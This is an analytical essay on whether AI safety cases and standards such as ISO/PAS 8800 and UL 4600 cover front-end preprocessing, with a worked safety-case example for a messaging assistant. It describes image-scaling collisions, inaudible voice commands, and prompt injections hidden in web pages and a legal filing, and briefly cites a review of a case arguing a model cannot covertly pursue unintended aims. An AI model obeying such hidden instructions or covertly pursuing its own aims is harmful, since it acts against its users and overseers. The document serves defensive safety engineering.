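ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the two older approaches to cover AI. It sets out principles for an "assurance argument" that each project writes for itself. ISO explains that uses of AI in vehicles vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on products or processes. Clause 8 covers these arguments, clause 9.5.3 the definition of the inputs that the AI must handle, and clause 12.5 testing.

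*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the standard to a system that recognizes traffic signs. The system preprocesses the image, finds possible signs and classifies them. Preprocessing may include adjusting light levels, removing sensor noise and resizing, so resizing is part of the system that the safety argument has to cover.

Hawkins also lets preprocessing reject images that are too dark, too noisy, or show signs of a damaged camera. A rejection could trigger a safe state for the whole vehicle. These checks would help with a blinded camera, but an image crafted for an image-scaling attack can pass all of them.

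The definition of inputs has a semantic part, which describes the roads and conditions in which the car must drive safely, and a syntactic part, which describes the data, including the size and resolution of the images. Hawkins leaves the figures to the designers, but those figures matter for the first safety requirement in the example, that the system must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.

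To take an illustration that is not in Hawkins's document, suppose the camera's image is W = 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of θ = 60°. For a sign s = 0.75 metres wide at a distance of d = 80 metres, the width in the image is

W · s / (2d · tan(θ/2)) ≈ 16 pixels.

If preprocessing shrinks the image to a width of 640 pixels, the sign is about 5 pixels wide, too narrow to show the letters. The resizing step and the model then both affect whether the system can meet the requirement.

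Hawkins lists several duties from ISO/PAS 8800 that would cover preprocessing without naming it:

- Developers must identify differences between the development environment and the one in which the AI will run, and evaluate their effect on safety. A model trained with one library's bilinear scaling and deployed with another's is a clear example of such a difference.
- They must test the integrated AI system as well as the components that can be tested alone. Since Hawkins counts preprocessing as part of the system, the integrated test should include it.
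- They must provide evidence for confidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties. A scaler that turns one picture into another arguably has such a property.

The example does not apply these duties to the resizing step. Hawkins derives three safety requirements, two machine-learning requirements and five data requirements, but none specifies how the system should resize an image. The example is explicitly incomplete, so the omission does not mean that ISO/PAS 8800 lets a developer ignore the scaler. But a developer who copied the example would have no specific reason to check the scaler.

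The robustness requirement covers rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. With three or four levels for each, there are 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3), and developers have to obtain data for every viable one. A car might meet any of these conditions without an attacker, and none involves infrared patterns or flickering lamps.

Hawkins reports adding artificial haze to images to test the chosen model in fog. The model met its accuracy target up to a haze level of 0.5. Such a test covers resizing only if the developers add the haze to the full-size image and then run the normal preprocessing.

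Another requirement is that the training images represent those from the car's own camera. In the example, they came from a different camera, which Hawkins accepts because its performance was comparable and its resolution identical. That similarity may be enough for ordinary scenes, but it is weak evidence about scenes an attacker has altered. Phan and colleagues made patterns that usually fooled a classifier when its images came through one image processor, but rarely when they came through another.

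A fleet could also miss one attacked sign in almost every frame, as happened in one of Zimmer and colleagues' drives, and still meet the 95% target if developers measure it as an average over many signs. The 2019 version of ISO's standard on intended functionality required a low overall probability of harm, and also that no scenario be systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle. It gave the example of a structure that always makes the car brake too hard. This rule concerned safety rather than security, but a test for hostile inputs could use the same principle.

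### Misleading data in UL 4600

UL 4600, a standard from the US standards organization UL (2023), covers sensor problems more broadly. It addresses safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and its scope includes operation with inaccurate, incomplete or "misleading" sensor data, as well as defects in data-processing functions. The word "misleading" fits an infrared pattern on a sign, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose.

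The scope also includes malicious physical acts and attacks, such as damage to a sensor. Clause 1.5 (in ANSI's numbering) leaves most details of information security to other documents, but it requires a security plan and includes some security topics that may be unique to autonomous vehicles. Shining a lamp at a camera therefore appears to be in scope, while tampering with a video file over a network is mainly a matter for the security plan.

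Section 8 contains the standard's specific sensor requirements. UL revised it for the previous edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022). UL does not prescribe particular equipment. For example, manufacturers don't have to use lidar, as Deborah Prince, who managed the standards programme, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Manufacturers presumably have the same freedom over infrared filters and scaling algorithms.

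UL provides lists of topics called prompt elements, which the developer has to consider before arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer may exclude a difficult condition from the vehicle's intended use, but then has to show that the exclusion doesn't itself create an unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow still needs a safe response to unexpected snow. By the same reasoning, a company could not deal with attacks that use light simply by excluding them from its cars' intended use.

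*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated vehicles and UL 4600 as a complement to them. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, describes UL 4600 as an umbrella under which companies can use the other standards.

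According to the guide, a company needs an independent assessor but can use one of its own staff, and the assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The company doesn't have to publish the safety case, so outsiders may know that a car conforms to UL 4600 but be unable to find out how its maker dealt with camera processing.

### Assumptions about general-purpose models

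A car manufacturer chooses the camera, the scaler and the model, and knows roughly where they will operate. The developer of a general-purpose model may provide it through a chat window, an API or a file that anyone can download, and the front end can be different in each case.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), sets out how a developer can argue that a model lacks the skills to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer identifies ways harm could happen, derives test tasks from them, defines the test settings, and connects the results to the claim.

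The test settings include the front end, because the model attempts every task through a tokenizer and, if the task includes screenshots, an image pipeline. These can affect the score, as happened when Zheng and colleagues regrouped the digits in arithmetic problems. A low score on a cyber task could also be partly due to how the tokenizer split the input.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* sets out more general duties, which include stating assumptions clearly and specifying the conditions under which the argument is valid. For a hosted chatbot, one such assumption might be that users can send only text, which the company's server then tokenizes. This rules out attacks in which the attacker chooses how text is split into tokens, but the assumption fails if the company also accepts token IDs or releases the model's weights. A safety case for the hosted service that relies on this assumption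 would not apply to a downloaded copy of the model, even though the weights are identical.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* says a safety case should stay current throughout a system's life and can include analyses of individual components. A change to an image library would therefore be a reason to review the safety case, since a new default scaling method, such as the one Pillow introduced in 2020, can change a model's input even if the model stays the same.

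NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is useful for naming threats such as adversarial examples and indirect prompt injection, but it doesn't require anyone to test a particular front end.

A general requirement to state assumptions helps only if developers know they are making them. Xiao, Chen and colleagues examined sample programs that resized images by default. A developer who started from one of these could have written an honest list of assumptions and left out the scaler.

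### What each document covers

The table separates the parts of the front end that a document names from the parts that fall under a broader duty. The entries for ISO/PAS 8800 come partly from Hawkins's example.

| Document | Scope | Front-end matters it names | General duty that covers others | Outside its scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles that rely on sensing their surroundings | Variations in sensor input, windscreen optics, sensor mounting | Reduce risks from design and performance limits | Cybersecurity threats |
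| ISO/PAS 8800, with Hawkins's example | AI in road vehicles | Resizing, noise removal, image size and resolution (in the example) | Evaluate differences between development and use; test the integrated system | Vehicle-level hazard analysis |
| UL 4600 | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | Misleading sensor data, physical damage to sensors | Argue that the remaining risk is acceptable | Most details of information security |
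| *Safety cases for frontier AI* | The most capable general-purpose AI | None in its four components | State assumptions and the conditions for validity | Systems other than frontier AI |
| *Safety case template for frontier AI* | Claims that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities | None in its outline of the argument | Define the settings for each test | Risks other than cyber |

ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026 (stage code 90.92 for both), so the two documents may soon change.

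## Whether front-end design belongs in a safety case

Existing standards and guidance cover preprocessing mostly through general duties, so a company largely decides for itself how much to write about a scaler, a microphone or a tokenizer. The argument for including them has five premises:

1. A safety case makes a claim about a system in use, and that system includes its front end.
2. A test supports the claim only if the test inputs go through the same front end as real inputs.
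3. A new library, microphone or tokenizer can therefore make old test results irrelevant, even if the model stays the same.
4. Some front-end faults remove or replace information before the model receives it, so improving the model can't repair them.
5. Engineers can analyse many front-end steps completely, which they can't do with a neural network.

If these are right, a safety case should identify the front end its evidence covers and include an argument for every step whose failure could make the claim false.

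### Claims about models and claims about systems

Developers of general-purpose models often make claims about the model alone, which leaves the front end to whoever builds a product with the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize this in *AI safety is not a model property*. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can misuse. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it.

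Cullen's view is easier to defend, and it still allows a safety case to cover the front end. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) make a similar distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Upstream safety concerns a model apart from any particular use, while downstream safety concerns a system in its context, such as a self-driving car on certain roads. An upstream claim might be that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and for that it may be enough to record the front end used in the tests. A downstream claim might be that an assistant won't send messages on a stranger's instructions, which depends on every part of the system that the stranger can reach.

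Readers can't always tell which parts of an AI system a safety case covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also the software around it, including its memory, tools and guardrails.

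### Same model, different results

The software around a model can change its test results even when nobody is attacking. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, ran three language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in five software frameworks, with random sampling switched off. Running Llama 3.2 1B through the framework LangChain moved its scores by an average of 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights were identical, and the difference came from how LangChain prepared the prompt. Gemma's scores moved by at most 0.010 on average in any framework, so a check on one model doesn't show how much another's scores will change. Larger models may react differently.

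Adding or removing one row of pixels can change a vision-language model's answer about an image, because many of these models use an image's height and width to choose how to divide it into tiles or tokens. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo et al., 2026) gives an example in which a one-pixel difference in height made the model MiniCPM use two tiles instead of four, and it answered "1" instead of "24". Across seven models, one-pixel changes that altered the division flipped answers between right and wrong 5.59 percentage points more often than one-pixel changes that didn't.

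The choice of scaler has a smaller effect on ordinary accuracy. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) puts the accuracy gap between nearest-neighbour and bilinear scaling at 1% to 2%. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that differences of this kind between training and deployment also harm object detection and language tasks, and that the usual kinds of extra training help only a little.

Switching from Pillow's wide bilinear kernel to nearest-neighbour scaling makes it possible to hide pictures in the input. A routine accuracy test would hardly register this vulnerability, and a developer might reasonably ignore a 1% loss in accuracy. The safety case therefore needs to name the scaler as well as report the accuracy score.

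A change of hardware can matter just as much. According to The Debrief's *Ultrasonic Acoustic Attack*, the iPhone 6 Plus was the only device that resisted both forms of NUIT, the near-ultrasound attack. The researchers think this is probably because its amplifier has a lower gain than those in the newer iPhones they tested. If so, test results from that phone would not have been a reliable guide to how its successors would respond, even with the same version of Siri.

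### What the model can and cannot repair

When two images collide exactly, no improvement to the model helps. Cakiroglu and colleagues also calculate what this does to a test score. Suppose a test consists of pairs of images with opposite correct answers, and preprocessing makes a share κ of the pairs identical. A system that works only from the processed images scores exactly 50% on those pairs and at most 100% on the rest, so its overall accuracy can't exceed

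(1 − κ) · 1 + κ · ½ = 1 − κ/2.

If a tenth of the pairs collide, the limit is 95%, however good the model is.

Other front-end faults leave the information in place. Lin and colleagues studied 300 errors caused by a change in how the model divided the image. In 178 of them (59.3%), the model could still read the relevant text when told exactly what to read. Asking it to check its answer corrected only 33 of the 178. Several kinds of guidance together corrected 173, but some of that guidance relied on human annotations or reference answers, which a deployed system doesn't have. Changing the model also helped in the case of consistency training against unusual token splits.

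So the fourth premise holds for some faults but not others. This is a reason to examine the front end separately, because a developer who sees only a wrong answer can't tell whether to retrain the model or replace the scaler.

### How much of a front end engineers can analyse

The prospects for including a scaler's design in a safety case are good. Cakiroglu and colleagues could tell from the resize settings alone, without the model's weights or any queries to it, whether their method could construct colliding images. Their criterion also correctly predicted the result for a second type of model before they had made any image pairs for it.

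A microphone is harder to analyse, because researchers can't yet fully explain its response to laser light. Neural audio codecs and learned image filters are neural networks, so putting them in front of the model adds another part that nobody can fully analyse. The fifth premise therefore covers resizing, format conversion and character cleaning, while sensors and learned codecs need measurements.

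### What attackers have actually done

The most obvious objection is that these attacks rarely happen. There seems to be no public report of a criminal using image scaling or inaudible sound against a victim, although laboratory demonstrations go back to 2017.

Counting research demonstrations listed in incident monitors will overestimate the number of attacks. For example, the OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an entry in an automated monitor, describes work by researchers in China and Singapore. The monitor classified this as an "AI Incident" because harm was "realized or highly plausible", but an AI system wrote that explanation, and the entry names no victim.

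Attackers mostly use text. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, August 2026) reports on a court document with a hidden instruction telling AI models to side with its author. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month, for known forms of prompt injection. Most of what it found was crude, and much of it looked like pranks or experiments. But the malicious share of the detections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects the attacks to grow in number and sophistication.

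The search matched typical phrases in text, so it could not have found instructions in images or sound. A company would also have trouble noticing a scaling attack in its own records if it kept only the original uploads, which look harmless. The lack of reports is evidence that such attacks are rare, but weaker evidence than if somebody had looked for them.

Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published figures on how the prompt injections it detected on websites reached a model:

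| Delivery method | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Text that anyone can see on the page | 37.8% |
| Text stored in the page's code as an attribute | 19.8% |
| Text that the page's styling switches off | 16.9% |
| Text shrunk to nothing | 6.5% |
| Text in the same colour as the background | 4.9% |
| Text placed outside the visible area | 3.5% |
| Other | 10.6% |

Visible text was the most common single method, which supports the view that attackers choose the easiest route. But the five kinds of hidden text add up to 51.6%. They exploit a front-end mismatch between the page a browser displays and the text that software extracts for the model. One scam page also used invisible and look-alike characters. These figures measure attempts, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad-checking system.

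The incident with the largest known losses also involved the front end, but not resizing or compression. MITRE (2023), a US research organization, cites losses of more than $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system. The attackers used an app that imitated a camera and supplied a generated video. The attack violated the assumption that the pictures come from a real camera pointed at a real person, which belongs in any safety case for such a system.

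Past incidents are therefore a good reason to examine text extraction and the source of an image first, but a weaker reason to spend much effort on ultrasound attacks, unless a voice command could make the device do serious damage.

### Limits on what the system may do

A second objection is that how an attack gets in doesn't matter if the system can't do anything harmful. Trail of Bits takes roughly this view when it recommends confirmation before sensitive actions as the strongest protection.

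Some simple arithmetic supports it. Let rᵢ be the number of times a year that hostile input arriving by route i gets an assistant to attempt a harmful message, and let c be the share of these attempts that the user mistakenly approves. The number of harmful messages is then

c · (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ).

If, for illustration, there were 90 attempts a year through text and 10 through images, and c were 20%, there would be 20 harmful messages a year. A perfect defence for images would reduce that to 18, while a clearer confirmation screen that halved c would reduce it to 10. Halving c would also protect against routes nobody has thought of.

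The formula leaves out wrong answers, which can do harm even when there is no action to confirm. It also treats c as fixed, although users tire of approving requests, and a user who has just checked a harmless-looking image may be even less suspicious. In a system with tools, limits on actions should come first, but if people rely on the system's answers, evidence about the front end is still needed.

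### Longer documents

A safety case can also become too long for anyone to read properly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely approves a decision already made. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's worry that writing safety cases would have "bad epistemic effects", because researchers would start from the position that a model is safe and look for arguments to support it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises the same concern about motivated reasoning and adds that complexity leaves doubt, because nobody can be sure they have considered everything relevant.

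Reviewing a safety case also takes time. The six people who examined DeepMind's each spent about one day a week on it for three months. A separate chapter on every filter and file format would add to that work and might not make anyone safer.

These are good arguments against a uniform duty to document everything, but they are weaker against short, specific entries, because a statement such as "the server averages whole blocks of pixels" is easy to check and hard to explain away. Examining the front end early can also shorten the document. If a team limits uploads to the size the model accepts, it has no downscaling step to defend. This fits the comparison with aircraft in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, where engineers consider a plane safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

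How much detail is reasonable depends on what could go wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends matching the rigour of a safety case to its criticality, based on how severe the harm would be, how exposed people are to it, and whether anyone could still control the situation. A car's camera therefore deserves far more attention than the image upload in an app that suggests recipes.

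### An example: an assistant that can send messages

The following fragment is an illustration and does not come from any existing standard. It concerns an imaginary phone assistant that listens to speech, reads images and documents, and can send messages for its user. The developer wants to support this claim:

*Sound, images or text from a stranger will not make the assistant send a message that its user did not ask for.*

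The scope names the phone models, the version of the app and the version of the AI model. It excludes a thief who has the unlocked phone. The developer then splits the claim by step:

| Step | Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microphone and amplifier | Sound that people can't hear does not become a command | Tests in a room with each phone model | Stronger signals, differences between units |
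| Audio resampling and compression | No frequency above the limit turns into a false lower one | Recorded versions and settings, test tones through the finished app | Hostile noise within the range of speech |
| Image resizing | The preview shows what the model receives | Source code and settings of the scaler, comparison of preview and model input | Users who don't look, adversarial examples |
| Text extraction and tokenizer | The model receives no text that the user can't see, and outside text can't produce special tokens | Tests with complete documents and web pages, a vocabulary audit | New ways of hiding text |
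| Sending | No message leaves the phone until the user has approved the recipient and the full text | Attempts to send without approval | Users who approve without reading |

The last row isn't part of the front end, but the claim would be hard to defend without it. Adversarial examples, for instance, can get through a perfect scaler, and confirmation is the only barrier against them in this design.

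All the tests start from raw input. A tester plays sounds to a real phone and uploads files through the normal app. Loading a prepared recording straight into the speech recognizer is quicker but skips the microphone, where an inaudible command becomes audible. Likewise, starting with images already at the model's input size doesn't test the scaler.

The developer can check the preview exactly by comparing a digest of its pixels with a digest of the pixels that go to the model. A digest is a short code computed from data, and if two digests match, the data are for practical purposes identical. Cakiroglu and colleagues confirmed that their images collided by comparing digests of all the data that preprocessing produced, including its format and dimensions.

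Documents need a different comparison because the user sees a page, while the model may receive extracted text. In Howard's experiment, a preview of the page would have shown five questions, while the text contained six. The developer could show users the extracted text, or have software read the displayed page as an image and flag any text that appears only in the file.

The image tests should also cover different sizes. Lin and colleagues' results suggest testing each picture at sizes on both sides of the points where the model changes its tiling. Another option is to use the same tiling on both sides. In their experiments, this reduced disagreement on nearly identical images by 3 to 9 percentage points, but it didn't always improve accuracy, and the finer tiling used up to 44% more image tokens.

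Suppose the team tries 300 uploads with hidden content and none leads to an unapproved message. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent attempts would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The tests therefore support a failure rate below roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks like those tested. An adaptive attacker deliberately searches for inputs that still cause failures, so the safety case should report who attacked the system, how much they knew and how long they tried.

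### Deciding when to review the evidence

In ordinary software, a model's name isn't enough to identify what a user is running. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an account of programming with small open models, defines a deployment by six things: the exact model version, the compression of its weights, the software that runs the model, the parser and prompt template, the context settings and the program that sends the requests. A recipe that worked for one combination often failed for another. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also lists the software version, the source of the prompt template and the number format among the details others need to reproduce a result.

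For the imaginary assistant, the list of changes that trigger a review could be short:

- A supplier changes the microphone, its amplifier or the phone's case around it.
- An update changes a sampling rate, codec, scaler, tiling rule or file decoder.
- The developer changes the tokenizer, the prompt template or the way the app extracts text.
- The assistant gains a tool, a new type of input or a way to skip confirmation.

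A review need not repeat every test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that continuously updated safety cases can overload people with evidence, and many software updates don't affect the model's input. The team could keep a few hundred raw images, recordings and documents, with digests of what the model received from each. After an update, software would process the raw files again. If every digest matches and the change log lists nothing relevant, a brief note is enough. If any digest differs, an engineer has to find out why and repeat the affected tests.

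Matching digests don't prove that the new version treats every possible input as the old one did, so the stored inputs should include unusual sizes, formats and characters. The method doesn't work for a microphone, since two recordings of the same sound are never identical. The team would instead have to measure a sample of phones from each new production batch or hardware revision.

A company that rents its model has less control. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares open models hosted by different providers and concludes that "model name is not a sufficient operational unit", because providers use different context limits, safety software and compression. *DiFR* (2025) offers a way to spot-check whether a provider's output matches a reference configuration. In a small test of companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B, the match varied substantially. A poor match is a reason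 to ask questions but doesn't prove a fault, since it can come from heavy compression of the weights or from something harmless, such as a different prompt template.

Such checks require a reference copy of the model, which customers of a closed model don't have. These customers can instead run their own test inputs regularly and require the provider by contract to announce changes to image, audio and text processing. If the provider refuses, the safety case should list this as a remaining doubt. DeepMind's reviewers similarly recommended that a safety case for a model explain what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

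### A chatbot with only text

Most of this would be out of proportion for a chatbot that receives typed text, has no tools and runs on its developer's own server. It has no microphone, scaler or preview, and it can't send anything to anyone. Its front-end entry could fit in a paragraph:

*The server accepts text and rejects token IDs. It cleans the text once, before the filter and the model receive it, and outside text cannot produce special tokens. The entry records the versions of the tokenizer and prompt template. The developer has audited the vocabulary and repeats the audit when either the tokenizer or the model changes.*

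The prompt template belongs in this entry, even though no attacker can alter it, because Masoudian and colleagues found that prompt handling alone could shift a model's scores. A developer who evaluates the model with one template and deploys it with another has tested a slightly different system from the one in use.

A text-only chatbot can still be high-stakes. If a hospital used it to answer questions about doses, a misread drug name could hurt someone even if the chatbot had no tools and nobody attacked it, so the developer would have reason to test how the tokenizer splits the names of the drugs in use. If the company later lets users paste screenshots, the short entry no longer covers the product, and the safety case needs evidence about the image scaler before the feature goes live.
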